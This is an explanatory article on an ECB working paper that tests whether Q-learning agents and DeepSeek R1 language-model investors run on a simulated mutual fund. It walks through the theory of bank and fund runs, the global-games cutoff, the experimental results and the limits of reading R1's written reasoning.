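# The ECB study of AI investors and fund runs: why Q-learning agents redeemed together and language models did not

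## Runs on funds, and the study that tested AI investors

A run is a rush to take money out of a bank or an investment fund, driven by each person's fear that the others will leave first. In *Ex Machina*, a working paper published by the European Central Bank (ECB) in May 2026, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues tested whether artificial investors would run. They filled a simulated fund with one of two kinds of program. Q-learning agents used a simple algorithm to learn by trial and error. Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, worked from a written description of the situation.

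When the fund could default, the Q-learning investors pulled their money out together, even from funds so sound that staying was the better choice whatever the others did. The risk of default barely changed the behaviour of the LLM investors, but they failed to coordinate in a middle range of conditions, where economic theory allows either that everyone stays or that everyone leaves. Some left and some stayed, although all had received the same instructions.

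### Why investors leave a fund together

A mutual fund pools money from many investors and buys stocks or bonds with it. Each investor holds shares in the pool. An investor who wants to get out can redeem shares, which means the fund takes them back and pays cash, so the investor doesn't have to find a buyer. The price per share, called the net asset value, is the value of the fund's holdings at that day's closing prices divided by the number of shares.

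Chen, Goldstein and Jiang (2010), in *Payoff complementarities and financial fragility*, trace the danger of a run to timing. US funds calculate the net asset value at 4 pm. In the years they studied, most funds accepted orders until just before then, so managers usually learned the size of the day's redemptions only the next day. By then, the price for investors who were leaving was already set. The fund mostly sells assets to pay them afterwards. It pays commissions on these sales, and a large sale in a thin market pushes the price down. These costs fall on the investors who stayed.

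A made-up fund shows how this can start a run. Ten investors hold one share each, and every share is worth 100. If the fund keeps its investments they will grow by 10 percent. But its assets are hard to sell, and to raise 100 in cash today it has to give up assets worth 125. Anyone who redeems gets 100, as long as the money lasts. What a stayer gets depends on the others:

| Other investors who redeem | What staying pays |
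|---|---|
| 0 | 110 |
| 2 | 103 |
| 3 | 98 |
| 5 | 82.50 |
| 7 | 46 |

An investor should stay if they expect everyone else to stay, but redeem if they expect three or more of the others to redeem, which leaves the rest worse off. Expecting a run is therefore enough to cause one, even though nothing is wrong with the fund's investments. Economists call this strategic complementarity, where the more people take an action, the more the next person gains by taking it.

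The penalty for a quick sale in this example is steep (Anand and colleagues use the same figure in their baseline). For ordinary US stock funds, Chen and colleagues use an earlier estimate that forced trading costs about 2.2 percent of the amount traded. They calculate that in a month of very heavy redemptions, when a fifth of the fund's assets leave, the investors who stay lose about 0.37 percent of their investment. If 37 percent leave, they lose about 0.76 percent. They think investors in funds with hard-to-sell assets could reasonably fear losing 1 percent or more in a month just because of other people's redemptions. That loss is far from ruinous, but it may be enough to make investors leave if they watch returns closely and can switch funds cheaply.

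### The older theory of bank runs

Economists first developed this logic for banks. In *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, Diamond (2007) traces the problem to a mismatch between deposits, which customers can withdraw at any time, and the bank's loans, which are hard to sell quickly at a high price.

The standard model of bank runs comes from Diamond and Dybvig's *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983). Each depositor gives the bank one unit of money, which the bank invests in projects that pay well if they last two periods but return only the original unit if the bank stops them after one. Some depositors will need their money early, but nobody knows in advance which ones. So the bank promises a fixed sum, somewhat more than one unit, to anyone who withdraws early. This insures depositors against needing their money early, and the bank can afford it as long as only those who need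 the money withdraw early.

The bank cannot pay everyone in full if all its depositors withdraw. Suppose it has promised 1.10 to each of 100 depositors, and can raise 100 by stopping every project. It can pay 90 depositors in full, which leaves 1 for the other ten to share. The bank serves people in the order they arrive, so anyone who expects a rush has good reason to withdraw early.

The model therefore has two equilibria, which are patterns of choices in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. In one, depositors who can wait do so, and in the other everyone panics. Diamond and Dybvig stress that the panic can bring down even a healthy bank, and that the shift in expectations behind it could depend on almost anything. They also show that a bank that promised exactly one unit would be safe from runs, but its depositors would gain nothing over holding the projects themselves.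 Their remedies instead change what depositors expect. The bank can suspend withdrawals past a certain point, or the government can insure deposits, so that a depositor who could wait has no reason to withdraw early.

A mutual fund makes no such fixed promise. When its investments lose value, the price at which investors redeem falls too. This reduces the advantage of leaving early but does not remove it, because the redemption price leaves out most of the cost that redemptions cause. Chen and colleagues mention runs on German real estate funds in 2006 and on US money market funds in September 2008.

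### Evidence from real redemptions

It is hard to show that investors leave *because* they expect others to leave, since they may all be reacting to the same bad news. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by comparing funds in which other investors' redemptions should matter a lot with funds in which they should matter little. They used data on 4,393 US stock funds from 1995 to 2005 and classed 1,227 of them as illiquid, meaning they held assets that are costly to sell, such as shares in small companies or in a single emerging market.

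Investors in illiquid funds reacted more strongly to bad results. Among funds doing worse than their market benchmark, a further drop of one percentage point in monthly performance was associated with a fall in net inflows of 0.27 percent of assets in liquid funds and 0.41 percent in illiquid ones. Illiquid funds also began to have net outflows at a smaller monthly shortfall, about 0.8 percent compared with 1.6 percent for liquid funds.

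Two other explanations could produce the same pattern. First, bad results might predict further bad results more reliably in illiquid funds, which would justify leaving regardless of what other investors did. Chen and colleagues found no evidence of this in the funds themselves, after excluding months of heavy outflows, or in 142 closed-end funds, which hold similar assets but do not let investors withdraw. Second, illiquid funds might attract more alert investors. But the extra sensitivity almost disappeared in funds owned mostly by large institutions, as the theory predicts, since a large investor has less to fear from the actions of others. Large investors did show it when they held shares in funds full of small investors, so the same type of investor behaved differently depending on who else was in the fund.

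The evidence is still indirect. Nobody observed what these investors expected, the sample of institutional funds is fairly small, and most of the months were calm. But bad news alone doesn't easily explain the result on large investors. Goldstein, Jiang and Ng (2017) later found a similar link between illiquid assets and outflows in corporate bond funds.

The 2010 paper also contains a small mathematical model of redemptions. Anand and colleagues built their experiment on a version of it in which programs choose whether to redeem.

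### How a Q-learning investor learns

Christopher Watkins invented Q-learning in his PhD thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*. Royal Holloway describes the method as a model of learning from rewards and punishments. A Q-learning program learns by trying actions and recording how they turn out, so it doesn't need to be given the rules of its situation.

The record is a table in which each row stands for a state, a situation the program can tell apart from others. In the ECB study, each state is one of 75 bands of the fundamentals, a number from 0 to 1 for how well the fund's investments will do. The table has one column for redeeming and one for staying until the investments pay out. Each cell holds a Q-value, the program's running estimate of what that choice pays in that state.

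In each round, or episode, the program finds the row for the current state and normally takes the choice with the higher Q-value. Now and then it picks at random instead. This is exploration, and without it a program might settle on whichever choice happened to look better at the start. Then the payoff arrives, and the program updates the cell for the choice it made:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × payoff

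The learning rate α is the weight on the newest payoff. Anand and colleagues set it to 0.1 in their main experiments. Suppose that in some state the Q-value of staying is 1.20 and that of redeeming is 1.00. The investor stays and receives a payoff of 1.60. The new Q-value of staying is 0.9 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 1.60 = 1.24, a tenth of the way from the old estimate to the latest payoff. The Q-value of redeeming remains at 1.00 because the investor did not redeem and so learned nothing about it.

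This rule gives recent payoffs more weight in the estimate. After seven more updates, a payoff carries less than half of its original weight. If the program stops making a choice, that choice keeps its last Q-value, even if the value is wrong, until the program happens to try it again while exploring.

In the study, investors explore less as training goes on. The chance that an investor chooses at random starts close to 1 and is multiplied by 0.99999 after each episode. It falls to about 37 percent after 100,000 episodes and is below 1 percent when training ends after 500,000. Each investor makes roughly 100,000 random choices in total. Anand and colleagues justify the decline by arguing that exploration is a form of training, and training costs money. They repeated the whole process 25 times from scratch.

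Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the method eventually finds the correct values if three conditions hold. The program must keep trying every choice in every state forever, the learning rate must shrink at a suitable pace, and the average payoff of a choice must depend only on the state and the choice. The ECB study meets none of these conditions, because exploration dies away, α stays fixed, and the payoff of staying depends on what the other investors are learning at the same time. (The original rule also adds the estimated value of the next state, which has no role here because each episode is a complete game.) So these investors were not guaranteed to find the best choice.

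### What an LLM investor is

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a huge amount of text to predict the next word. In the study, each LLM investor is a single request to DeepSeek's R1-0528, a model released in 2025. The request contains a short prompt describing the model's role as one of a number of active investors in a mutual fund and its goal of maximising its return. The prompt also gives the payoff from redeeming and the method for calculating the payoff from staying. It ends with an instruction to answer in one word, "redeem" or "stay".

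The model receives a separate request for each of the thirty investors. The investors cannot communicate, and they do not remember earlier rounds. Anand and colleagues set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to zero. They ran the exercise three times to allow for any remaining variation.

Before giving its one-word answer, R1 writes a long passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, in which it typically calculates payoffs and considers what other investors might do. Anand and colleagues chose this model largely because they could extract the passage in full. They then had a separate LLM identify in each investor's text the expectation about other investors that settled the decision, along with the reason for it, and sort these into a few standard categories. This let them report that investors with identical prompts had formed different expectations.

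They defend the method on the grounds that asking the model afterwards to explain its choice might only produce a rationalisation. That seems right, but the method assumes that the written working reflects what led to the answer. It also relies on one language model to interpret another.

A Q-learning investor never sees the payoff rule and plays half a million times, while an LLM investor gets the rule in writing and plays once. Some of the difference in their behavior may therefore come from their information and experience rather than their design. Anand and colleagues list LLMs that learn through repeated play as a subject for future research.

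### Where the study comes from, and two easy misreadings

Kartik Anand works at the Deutsche Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, and Sophia Kazinnik at Stanford University. Agnese Leonello is in the ECB's research department, and Ettore Panetti is at the University of Naples Federico II. Their paper first circulated in September 2025 as Discussion Paper 20681 of the Centre for Economic Policy Research (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2025, *Ex Machina*). The ECB version, Working Paper 3225, is dated 6 May 2026 on the ECB's page on Kazinnik. A short summary for general readers, the ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), followed on 21 May as Research Bulletin 143.

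The working paper has the ECB's name on its cover, but the conclusions are the four economists' own. The paper carries a disclaimer that it should not be reported as representing the bank's views, and the economists repeat this in the bulletin.

The experiments are closer to a bank run than to stock trading, although the bulletin opens with the figure that algorithmic trading based on machine learning accounts for 60 to 70 percent of share trading volume in the United States and other large markets. The AI investors place no orders, and there is no market price for them to move. Each one only decides whether to redeem a fund share or keep it, and redeeming pays the same fixed amount throughout the main experiments.

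No people took part in the experiments. When Anand and colleagues refer to a human investor benchmark, they mean the predictions of the mathematical model, in which investors calculate correctly and care only about their average return. The experiments can therefore show that Q-learning investors redeem more than the model predicts, but not that they redeem more than people would. The working paper's non-technical summary suggests that human investors, unlike LLMs, naturally share expectations and conventions that help them coordinate, but none of the experiments measured this.

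## The redemption game and what theory predicts

All the experiments use versions of one game. A fund has 50 investors with one share each, and every share is worth 1 today. Thirty of the investors are active. Each of them chooses whether to redeem now or stay until the fund's investments pay out, without knowing what the others have chosen. The other twenty are passive and always stay. Redeeming pays 1. Staying pays:

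(N − W(1 + λ)) / (N − W) × R1 × R × θ

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | all investors in the fund | 50 |
| A | active investors | 30 |
| W | other active investors who redeem | 0 to 29 |
| R1 | value of a share today, and the payoff from redeeming | 1 |
| λ | illiquidity, the extra share of assets the fund must sell to raise cash | 0.25 |
| R | growth of the investments when fundamentals are perfect | 2 |
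| θ | the fundamentals | 25 values from 0.4 to 1 |

The last three terms, R1 × R × θ, give what a share would earn if nobody redeemed. Money in the fund doubles when θ is 1 and only keeps its value when θ is 0.5. The fraction in front shows how redemptions reduce that amount. Each redemption uses up assets worth 1.25, so after W redemptions the fund has 50 − 1.25W left for the other 50 − W investors.

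Anand and colleagues took the passive investors from the model of Chen and colleagues, who included them for two reasons. Many real investors rarely review their portfolios, and if only some investors can leave, the fund can't run out of money, which keeps the mathematics much simpler. In Anand and colleagues' game, the fund can pay up to 40 redeeming investors in full, so it can always pay the 30 active ones.

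### A fund with fundamentals of 0.65

Suppose θ is 0.65, so that a share will grow to 1.30 if everyone stays.

| Others who redeem | Assets left in the fund | Assets per remaining investor | What staying pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| 10 | 37.50 | 0.94 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 25 | 0.83 | 1.08 |
| 24 | 20 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| 29 | 13.75 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

The damage grows faster as more investors redeem, because fewer remain to share it. The first ten redemptions cost a remaining investor about 0.08, and the last nine cost about 0.23.

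Staying and redeeming pay the same when 24 others redeem. An investor should stay if sure that fewer will redeem, and redeem if sure that more will. The break-even number depends on the fundamentals. At θ = 0.55 it is between 13 and 14, so much less pessimism is enough to justify redeeming. At θ = 0.75, redeeming makes sense only if all 29 others redeem too.

At 0.65, "all stay" is an equilibrium, since anyone who left would give up 1.30 for 1. "All redeem" is also an equilibrium, since anyone who stayed behind alone would get 0.85 instead of 1. Everybody is worse off when all redeem, with active investors getting 1 each instead of 1.30 and passive investors ending up with about 0.81.

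When all investors know the fundamentals, a partial run cannot be an equilibrium in this game, so either everyone redeems or nobody does. Suppose 15 investors redeem and 15 stay. Each redeemer faces only 14 redemptions by others, well short of 24, and would do better by staying. More generally, an investor who redeems always faces one fewer redemption by others than an investor who stays, so if redeeming is worthwhile for the first, it is even more worthwhile for the second.

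### The two bounds

If θ is below 1/R = 0.50, redeeming is better for an investor whatever the others do. Staying pays most when nobody redeems, and even then it pays only 2θ, which is less than 1. Anand and colleagues call 0.50 the efficient redemption bound.

Staying pays least when all 29 others redeem. It beats redeeming even then if θ is above:

1/R × (N − (A − 1)) / (N − (A − 1)(1 + λ)) = 0.5 × 21 / 13.75 ≈ 0.764

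This is the no-redemption bound, which the paper gives as 0.77. (The proof in the paper's appendix prints the fraction upside down, which would put the upper bound at about 0.33, below the lower one.) Between the two bounds, "all redeem" and "all stay" are both equilibria, for the same reasons as at 0.65.

Redemptions that are efficient for the active investors can still be wasteful for the fund as a whole. At θ = 0.45, each active investor gains by redeeming, since staying pays at most 0.90. But the forced sales hurt the passive investors so much that all 50 investors together receive 41.25 if the active ones leave, compared with 45 if everyone stays. Counting everybody, mass redemption is wasteful whenever θ is above 0.40. The study counts redemptions as excessive only above 0.50, so its measure is lenient.

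### How private signals leave one cutoff

Between the bounds, the theory so far does not predict which of the two outcomes will happen. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, attribute this to two simplifying assumptions. The first is that every investor knows the fundamentals exactly and knows that the others do too. The second is that, in equilibrium, every investor is certain of what the others will do. Together these assumptions let investors coordinate their expectations perfectly on either outcome.

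A global game relaxes this by giving each player a private signal, which is a slightly wrong reading of the fundamentals. In the ECB study, the error is equally likely to take any value between −η and η. With η = 0.05 and true fundamentals of 0.60, signals range from 0.55 to 0.65.

van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, worked out what happens with two players who have two choices each. Morris and Shin use one of their examples. Two players decide whether to invest. Investing pays θ if the other player also invests and θ − 1 if not, and staying out pays 0. If both know θ and it lies between 0 and 1, they may both invest or both stay out. With private signals only one pattern survives, in which each invests when their signal is above one half. That is also the rule for someone who thinks the other player is equally likely to do either. Game theorists call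 the outcome it selects risk-dominant.

The same reasoning works in the redemption game. When the errors are tiny, an investor whose signal is exactly 0.50 can't tell whether it is high or low compared with the others' signals, so the number of investors with lower signals is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 29. Those investors will redeem whatever the others do. Averaged over these thirty possibilities, the fraction in the payoff formula is about 0.874, and staying pays at most 0.87 on average. So the investor at 0.50 redeems, as do those with slightly higher signals. That gives investors with signals a little higher still a reason to redeem, and the argument repeats.

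It also runs downwards from the upper bound. An investor with a signal of 0.764 knows that everyone with a higher signal will stay, so staying pays at least 1.34 on average. They stay, which reassures investors with slightly lower signals. The two arguments close in on a single signal, at which an investor is indifferent when every number of redemptions is equally likely:

0.874 × 2 × θ = 1, so θ ≈ 0.572

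The cutoff is A / (R × S), where S is the sum of the fraction over W = 0 to 29. S is about 26.23, so the cutoff is 30 / (2 × 26.23), or 0.572. This formula is exact only for vanishingly small errors, but at η = 0.05 the cutoff differs by only about 0.003. The cutoff is much nearer the lower bound than the upper because most of the possible numbers of redemptions do little damage.

Each investor should redeem if their signal is below 0.572 and stay if it is above. Investors can now split when the fundamentals are close to the cutoff, because some receive signals below it and others receive signals above it. With η = 0.05 and true fundamentals of 0.60, about 22 percent of the active investors should redeem.

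*Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (Morris and Shin, 1998) applied this method to speculators attacking a currency. *Demand-Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs* (Goldstein and Pauzner) extended it to banks. This required a new proof because the incentive to withdraw is strongest when the bank is about to go bankrupt and weakens after that, since latecomers may get nothing. The redemption game avoids this problem because the fund can always pay.

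Goldstein and Pauzner stress that runs are still panics even when there is a single cutoff. Between 0.50 and 0.572, investors in the ECB game leave because they fear that others will, even though the fund would have paid them more if they had all stayed. The fundamentals matter mainly because they shape what investors believe about each other.

Morris and Shin describe a simpler way to reach the same choice. The investor estimates θ from the signal, assumes that every level of participation by the others is equally likely, and picks the action with the higher expected payoff. The assumption is false away from the cutoff, since an investor with a very good signal should expect most others to stay, but the resulting choice is still correct. An investor who switches at 0.572 may therefore not have worked through the whole chain of beliefs.

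### Why default risk should make no difference

In the basic game, a stayer's payoff rises smoothly with the fundamentals. Anand and colleagues also use a version with default risk, where θ is the probability that the investments succeed. In this version, stayers receive the full return (R = 2) with probability θ and nothing otherwise.

At θ = 0.65, if nobody redeems, staying used to pay 1.30 for certain. Now it pays 2 with 65 percent probability and 0 otherwise, so the average is still 0.65 × 2 = 1.30. The average is also unchanged for any other number of redemptions, so both bounds and the cutoff stay the same if investors are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average payoff.

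Many people dislike risk. For someone who values money by its square root, which is a fairly mild dislike of risk, a 65 percent chance of 2 is worth 0.65 × √2 ≈ 0.92, less than the value of a certain 1. They would redeem at any θ below about 0.71, even if they were sure that everyone else would stay. Goldstein and Pauzner's model has the same all-or-nothing return, but its depositors dislike risk, so the spread of possible payoffs affects when they run.

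The argument also assumes that investors know the average. An investor who has to estimate it from experience could get it wrong and redeem too often without disliking risk. So extra redemptions under default risk would not by themselves show that an artificial investor was cautious by design.

### The four predictions

Anand and colleagues test four predictions:

1. When everyone knows the fundamentals, all active investors redeem below 0.50 and none redeem above the no-redemption bound. In between, either outcome can occur.
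2. Default risk does not change how many investors redeem.
3. With private signals, everyone redeems when fundamentals are very weak and nobody does when they are very strong. In between, the share who redeem falls, or at least does not rise, as fundamentals improve.
4. Fragility increases with illiquidity.

The paper also predicts that, with private signals, the share of redemptions falls as η rises. It calls η the precision of the signal, but η is the width of the errors, so a larger η means a less precise signal. Under the paper's formula, wider errors reduce redemptions when fundamentals are just below the cutoff and increase them when they are just above it.

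Fragility is the average share of active investors who redeem when fundamentals are above 0.50. The formulas show how it should grow. The last column of the table below assumes almost exact signals and fundamentals spread evenly between 0.50 and 1.

| Illiquidity (λ) | No-redemption bound | Cutoff with private signals | Fragility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.513 | 3% |
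| 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.572 | 14% |
| 0.35 | 0.97 | 0.607 | 21% |

If the fund can sell its assets at full value (λ = 0), redemptions don't hurt anyone who stays, and the range with two equilibria disappears. At λ = 0.35, the highest value in the study, a run is possible in almost any fund whose investors all know the fundamentals. The cutoff moves much less, so private signals should prevent most of those runs.

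### What the game leaves out

Investors in the game decide once, all at the same time. Real investors can wait a day, see whether money is leaving the fund, and then decide again. The Q-learning investors play many rounds, but each round starts with a full fund. Morris and Shin point out that people who deal with each other repeatedly can often reach better outcomes than a one-off game allows.

The investors also can't talk to each other. Morris and Shin discuss a two-player case in which talking solves the problem. If neither player gains from misleading the other, both can report their signals honestly and invest whenever it is worthwhile for the pair. This may carry over to the fund, since an investor who redeems gets 1 whatever the others do and has nothing to gain by lying. But a result for two players doesn't guarantee that thirty investors could coordinate this way.

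The game also has no public news. An announcement that everybody hears can move a market more than its content seems to justify, because each listener knows that the others heard it too. Morris and Shin suggest this is why markets sometimes appear to overreact when central bankers state the obvious.

The game has no market price, so the thirtieth redemption costs the fund as much as the first. In a real market, heavy selling could push prices down further with each sale, making late redemptions more damaging than they are in the game.

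The ECB game is harsher than reality partly because it leaves out new investors. In the model of Chen and colleagues, new investors bring in cash that the fund can use to pay those who leave. A fund with good past returns may attract so much new money that it never has to sell assets, so its investors have no reason to run. The ECB game therefore best describes a fund that has stopped attracting new investors.

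Fund managers in the game also do nothing to protect their funds from redemptions. Chen and colleagues report that almost all the funds they studied kept some cash, usually 1 to 5 percent of assets. This covers small outflows, but the fund must later sell assets to rebuild its reserve unless new money arrives. Some funds reserved the right to suspend redemptions or to pay in securities instead of cash, but they almost never did either to ordinary investors. A 2005 rule from the US Securities and Exchange Commission let funds charge a redemption fee of up to 2 percent and keep it for the remaining investors. Such a fee could in theory remove the advantage of leaving first, but it usually applied only to people who had held their shares for a short time. Many funds chose not to charge it, partly because they were competing for customers who wanted easy access to their money.

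## First experiment: everyone knows the fund's condition

In the first experiment, the fund cannot default and every investor learns the exact fundamentals before choosing. Each investor is uncertain only about what the other 29 active investors will do. Anand and colleagues ran the experiment separately with each kind of investor.

The Q-learning investors trained for 500,000 episodes in each of 25 rounds. The fundamentals could take 25 values, spaced 0.025 apart. If the values came up equally often, an investor saw each one about 20,000 times per round and chose at random about 4,000 of those times. The LLM investors, each a separate request to DeepSeek's R1, had no practice. They made 90 decisions at each value, 30 in each of three rounds.

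As a check, Anand and colleagues first ran the game with a single active investor. Nobody else could redeem, so staying paid exactly 2θ regardless of illiquidity. Both kinds of investor switched from redeeming to staying at around θ = 0.50, the correct threshold. Both could therefore handle the basic choice, so any different behaviour with thirty investors had to come from the presence of the others.

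### What thirty investors did

With thirty active investors, both kinds of investor still matched the theory outside the two bounds. Everyone redeemed when fundamentals were below 0.50, and everyone stayed when they were above the no-redemption bound of about 0.77.

The Q-learning investors still acted together between the bounds, where theory allows either outcome. Across training rounds, they consistently all redeemed at 0.55 and all stayed at 0.575.

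Some LLM investors redeemed and others stayed at the same fundamentals, and the share who redeemed fell as the fundamentals improved. This split lowers investors' payoffs, mostly for those who leave. If 15 of the 30 redeem when θ is 0.65, each of them gets 1 but would have got 1.17 by staying. The investors who stay get 1.16, compared with 1.30 if nobody had left.

A split like this could in principle be a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which each investor redeems at random with the probability that makes redeeming and staying equally good for the others. In this game, that probability rises from about 45 percent at θ = 0.55 to about 82 percent at θ = 0.65, because when fundamentals are better, more investors have to redeem before redeeming becomes worthwhile. The LLM investors redeemed less as fundamentals improved, so this equilibrium doesn't explain their behaviour.

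### Why the Q-learning investors switched near 0.56

Anand and colleagues compare the Q-learning investors to people using level-k reasoning, a model of how players with limited foresight play a game. A level-0 player chooses at random. A level-1 player assumes everyone else is at level 0 and picks the best reply.

A level-1 investor would imagine each of the 29 others tossing a coin. On average 14.5 of them would redeem, and more than nine times out of ten the number would be between 10 and 19. To find out what staying pays, the investor takes the fraction in the payoff formula for every possible number of redemptions W, and weights it by the chance of getting W heads in 29 tosses. The weighted average is about 0.896. Staying and redeeming are equally good when:

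0.896 × 2 × θ = 1, so θ ≈ 0.558

The Q-learning investors redeemed below 0.558 and stayed invested above it, as a level-1 investor would. But their algorithm contains no model of the other investors, so level-1 reasoning does not explain why they behaved this way.

The training schedule may explain this result. In the earliest episodes almost every choice is random, so about half of the other investors redeem. At θ = 0.55, staying then pays 0.99 on average, slightly less than the 1 from redeeming. At θ = 0.575 it pays 1.03. As exploration fades, investors more often choose the action they estimate will pay more. At 0.55 more of them redeem, and the payoff from staying falls towards 0.72, its value when everyone else redeems. At 0.575 more of them stay, and the payoff from staying rises towards 1.15.

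If this is right, the random choices at the start of training decide which equilibrium the investors reach. Investors who mostly stayed at first might learn to stay at lower fundamentals.

Anand and colleagues also link the switch to risk dominance. In the two-player investment example, the risk-dominant choice was the best reply to someone equally likely to do either thing. They cite Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2023), among others, for the finding that independent Q-learning programs tend to end up in risk-dominant equilibria. With thirty players, "equally likely" could mean that each of the others tosses a coin, which gives a cutoff of 0.558, or that every number of redemptions from 0 to 29 is equally likely, which gives 0.572, the cutoff in the theory with private signals. The second belief makes very large runs more likely, so staying looks worse. In a June 2025 draft, Anand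 and colleagues acknowledge that risk dominance is ambiguous in principle when there are many players.

The working paper describes 0.558 as a perfect match for the observed switch, but the experiment can't distinguish these two versions because it tested no fundamentals between 0.55 and 0.575, where both cutoffs lie. Either way, the losses from panic are limited. Of the ten tested values strictly between the bounds, the Q-learning investors ran at only two, 0.525 and 0.55, where staying together would have paid them 1.05 and 1.10 instead of 1.

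### What the LLM investors expected of each other

The reasoning that R1 wrote before each answer offers a clue to why the LLM investors split. Anand and colleagues used a second language model to analyse these texts in two steps. It first took each text separately and identified the decisive belief about the other investors and the justification for it, with a quotation as evidence. It then sorted the results for all thirty investors in a round into categories.

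At θ = 0.55 the sorting produced four kinds of belief. The payoff formula shows what staying would pay under each, compared with 1 for redeeming:

| Belief about the other investors | What staying would pay | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| All will stay, because that is best for everyone | 1.10 | Stay |
| Each is equally likely to redeem or stay | 0.99 | Redeem |
| All will redeem, because that is safe | 0.72 | Redeem |
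| No belief, so prepare for the worst case | 0.72 | Redeem |

Each choice makes sense given the belief behind it. Judging by their texts, the LLM investors correctly worked out how many others would have to leave before redeeming became the better choice. They disagreed about whether that many would leave.

The justifications also fell into four groups. Some compared the payoffs in the two equilibria, and some started from the lack of information about other investors. A third group looked for the choice with the best guaranteed payoff, and a fourth used formal tools from game theory, such as comparing what an investor would lose by departing from each equilibrium.

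Outside the two bounds, where an investor's best choice doesn't depend on the other investors, almost none of the texts contained a belief about the others. Between the bounds, the share of investors expecting everyone to stay grew as fundamentals improved, although some remained pessimistic or undecided.

Anand and colleagues say that both the pessimistic and the undecided investors contributed to the split, but this can't be equally true across the whole range. An investor who thinks the others are equally likely to redeem or stay should redeem when fundamentals are at 0.55 but stay once they are above about 0.56. At 0.65, staying would pay that investor 1.16 on average. So in most of the range, only pessimism or worst-case thinking gives an investor a good reason to redeem.

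### How identical prompts led to different choices

All thirty LLM investors were the same model with the same prompt. An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token, and at temperature zero it always picks the one with the highest score, so identical prompts should produce identical texts.

In practice, computers round the numbers in these calculations, and the rounding can differ slightly from one request to the next. This rarely matters, but if two tokens have almost the same score, the difference can change which one the model picks. Everything the model writes afterwards depends on that token, so two texts that begin identically can end with different answers.

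Anand and colleagues attribute the varied answers to small numerical variations of this kind. They argue that these could change the decision only because the model was already close to the boundary between several valid approaches. The prompt explains the payoffs but gives no basis for predicting what the other investors will do. In the ECB bulletin, they say the varied answers reflect economic theory, which makes no single prediction in this range.

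Kazinnik gives a similar account in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Does artificial intelligence pose a threat to financial stability?* (2025), an interview about the study. She says each LLM investor reasons on its own and may expect different things from the others. She also recommends giving LLMs clear and precise information to make them more reliable. That advice doesn't fit this experiment very well, because the investors had exact, identical information about the fund and still disagreed, then agreed more when they were later given slightly wrong private signals. The prompt also didn't mention that the other investors were copies of the same model, which would have been a reason to expect them to choose alike.

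The thirty investors are thirty samples of one model's answer, so the share who redeem estimates how often that model answers "redeem". With 90 answers at each value, the estimate could be off by about 10 percentage points either way when the true share is near half. That is precise enough to show that the model gives both answers, but too rough to measure small differences between versions of the experiment.

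If each of 30 investors independently has an even chance of redeeming, nobody can predict what a particular investor will do, but the total who redeem will usually be between 10 and 20. In a fund with thousands of such investors, the share who redeem would barely vary.

The split may also depend on variations in how the computers do the arithmetic. Without them, all thirty investors would write the same text and make the same choice, so the fund would face either a full run or no redemptions. Real investors would probably still disagree because they would use different models and write their own prompts, but the experiment doesn't measure how much.

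R1 isn't the only model to give split answers. In the June 2025 draft, Anand and colleagues used two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini. When illiquidity was low (λ = 0.05), the o3-mini investors without memory of earlier rounds switched almost in a single step at about 0.51. The bounds are only 0.04 apart at that level of illiquidity, which leaves little room for disagreement. At λ = 0.35, redemptions started to fall at about 0.60, declined unevenly, and came close to zero only above 0.85. Changing the model could also move the point at which investors switched. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) likewise says that results from research on LLMs in games vary with the model and the prompt.

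### How far to trust the written reasoning

The match between beliefs and choices is partly a product of the sorting method. The sorting model received each investor's final decision along with the reasoning. It had instructions to find the one belief that drove the decision, even if the investor explored several scenarios. If an investor wavered between two views and then chose to redeem, this setup favored the view that justified redeeming. A fairer test would hide the decision and check whether the sorting model, or a human reader, could predict it from the reasoning.

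The categories were also partly suggested in advance. The sorting model received a list of four standard justifications and five standard beliefs, with an instruction to use no more than four categories of justification. At θ = 0.55 it reported all four listed justifications and every listed belief except the belief that others play the mixed-strategy equilibrium. But the list didn't completely determine the results, since in the later experiment with private signals the analysis reported a belief that wasn't on it.

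It is harder to tell whether the text shows what drove the decision. AI researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. R1's answer depends on the text that comes before it, so the reasoning can influence the choice. But the model may also favour one answer from the start, perhaps because of its training, and produce reasoning that leads there without mentioning that tendency.

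In the ECB bulletin, Anand and colleagues cite two observations as confirmation that beliefs drive redemptions. Investors' beliefs differ mostly between the bounds, where beliefs should matter, and redemptions fall as more investors expect others to stay. Both observations fit this account, but also fit a model that chose its answer first and then wrote a belief to match.

Researchers could test this more directly by editing the text. They could take a text that assumes everyone will stay, change that passage to say that everyone will leave, and let the model continue from there. If the decision usually changed too, the written belief would be influencing it. Until someone does this, the categories are better evidence of what the LLM investors wrote than of why they chose as they did.

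### Changing the words of the prompt

Anand and colleagues also worried that, because their prompt states the payoff formula in full, the model might recognise a familiar type of game and apply what it had learned about it in training. They therefore repeated the experiment with two other prompts.

The neutral prompt kept the formula but removed any mention of the fund. Investors became "participants" who chose between Action A, which stood for redeeming, and Action B, which stood for staying. The narrative prompt described the fund but left out the formula, so the investors had to work out the payoffs for themselves. It explained in ordinary language that each investor had put in $100,000 and that the fund would have to sell assets at a discount to pay anyone who left. In its example, raising $50,000 in cash meant selling assets worth $62,500 at the baseline illiquidity.

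| Prompt | Mentions a fund | States the formula | Redemptions between the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Yes | Yes | Split |
| Neutral | No | Yes | Split, but fewer redeem |
| Narrative | Yes | No | Much the same as the baseline |

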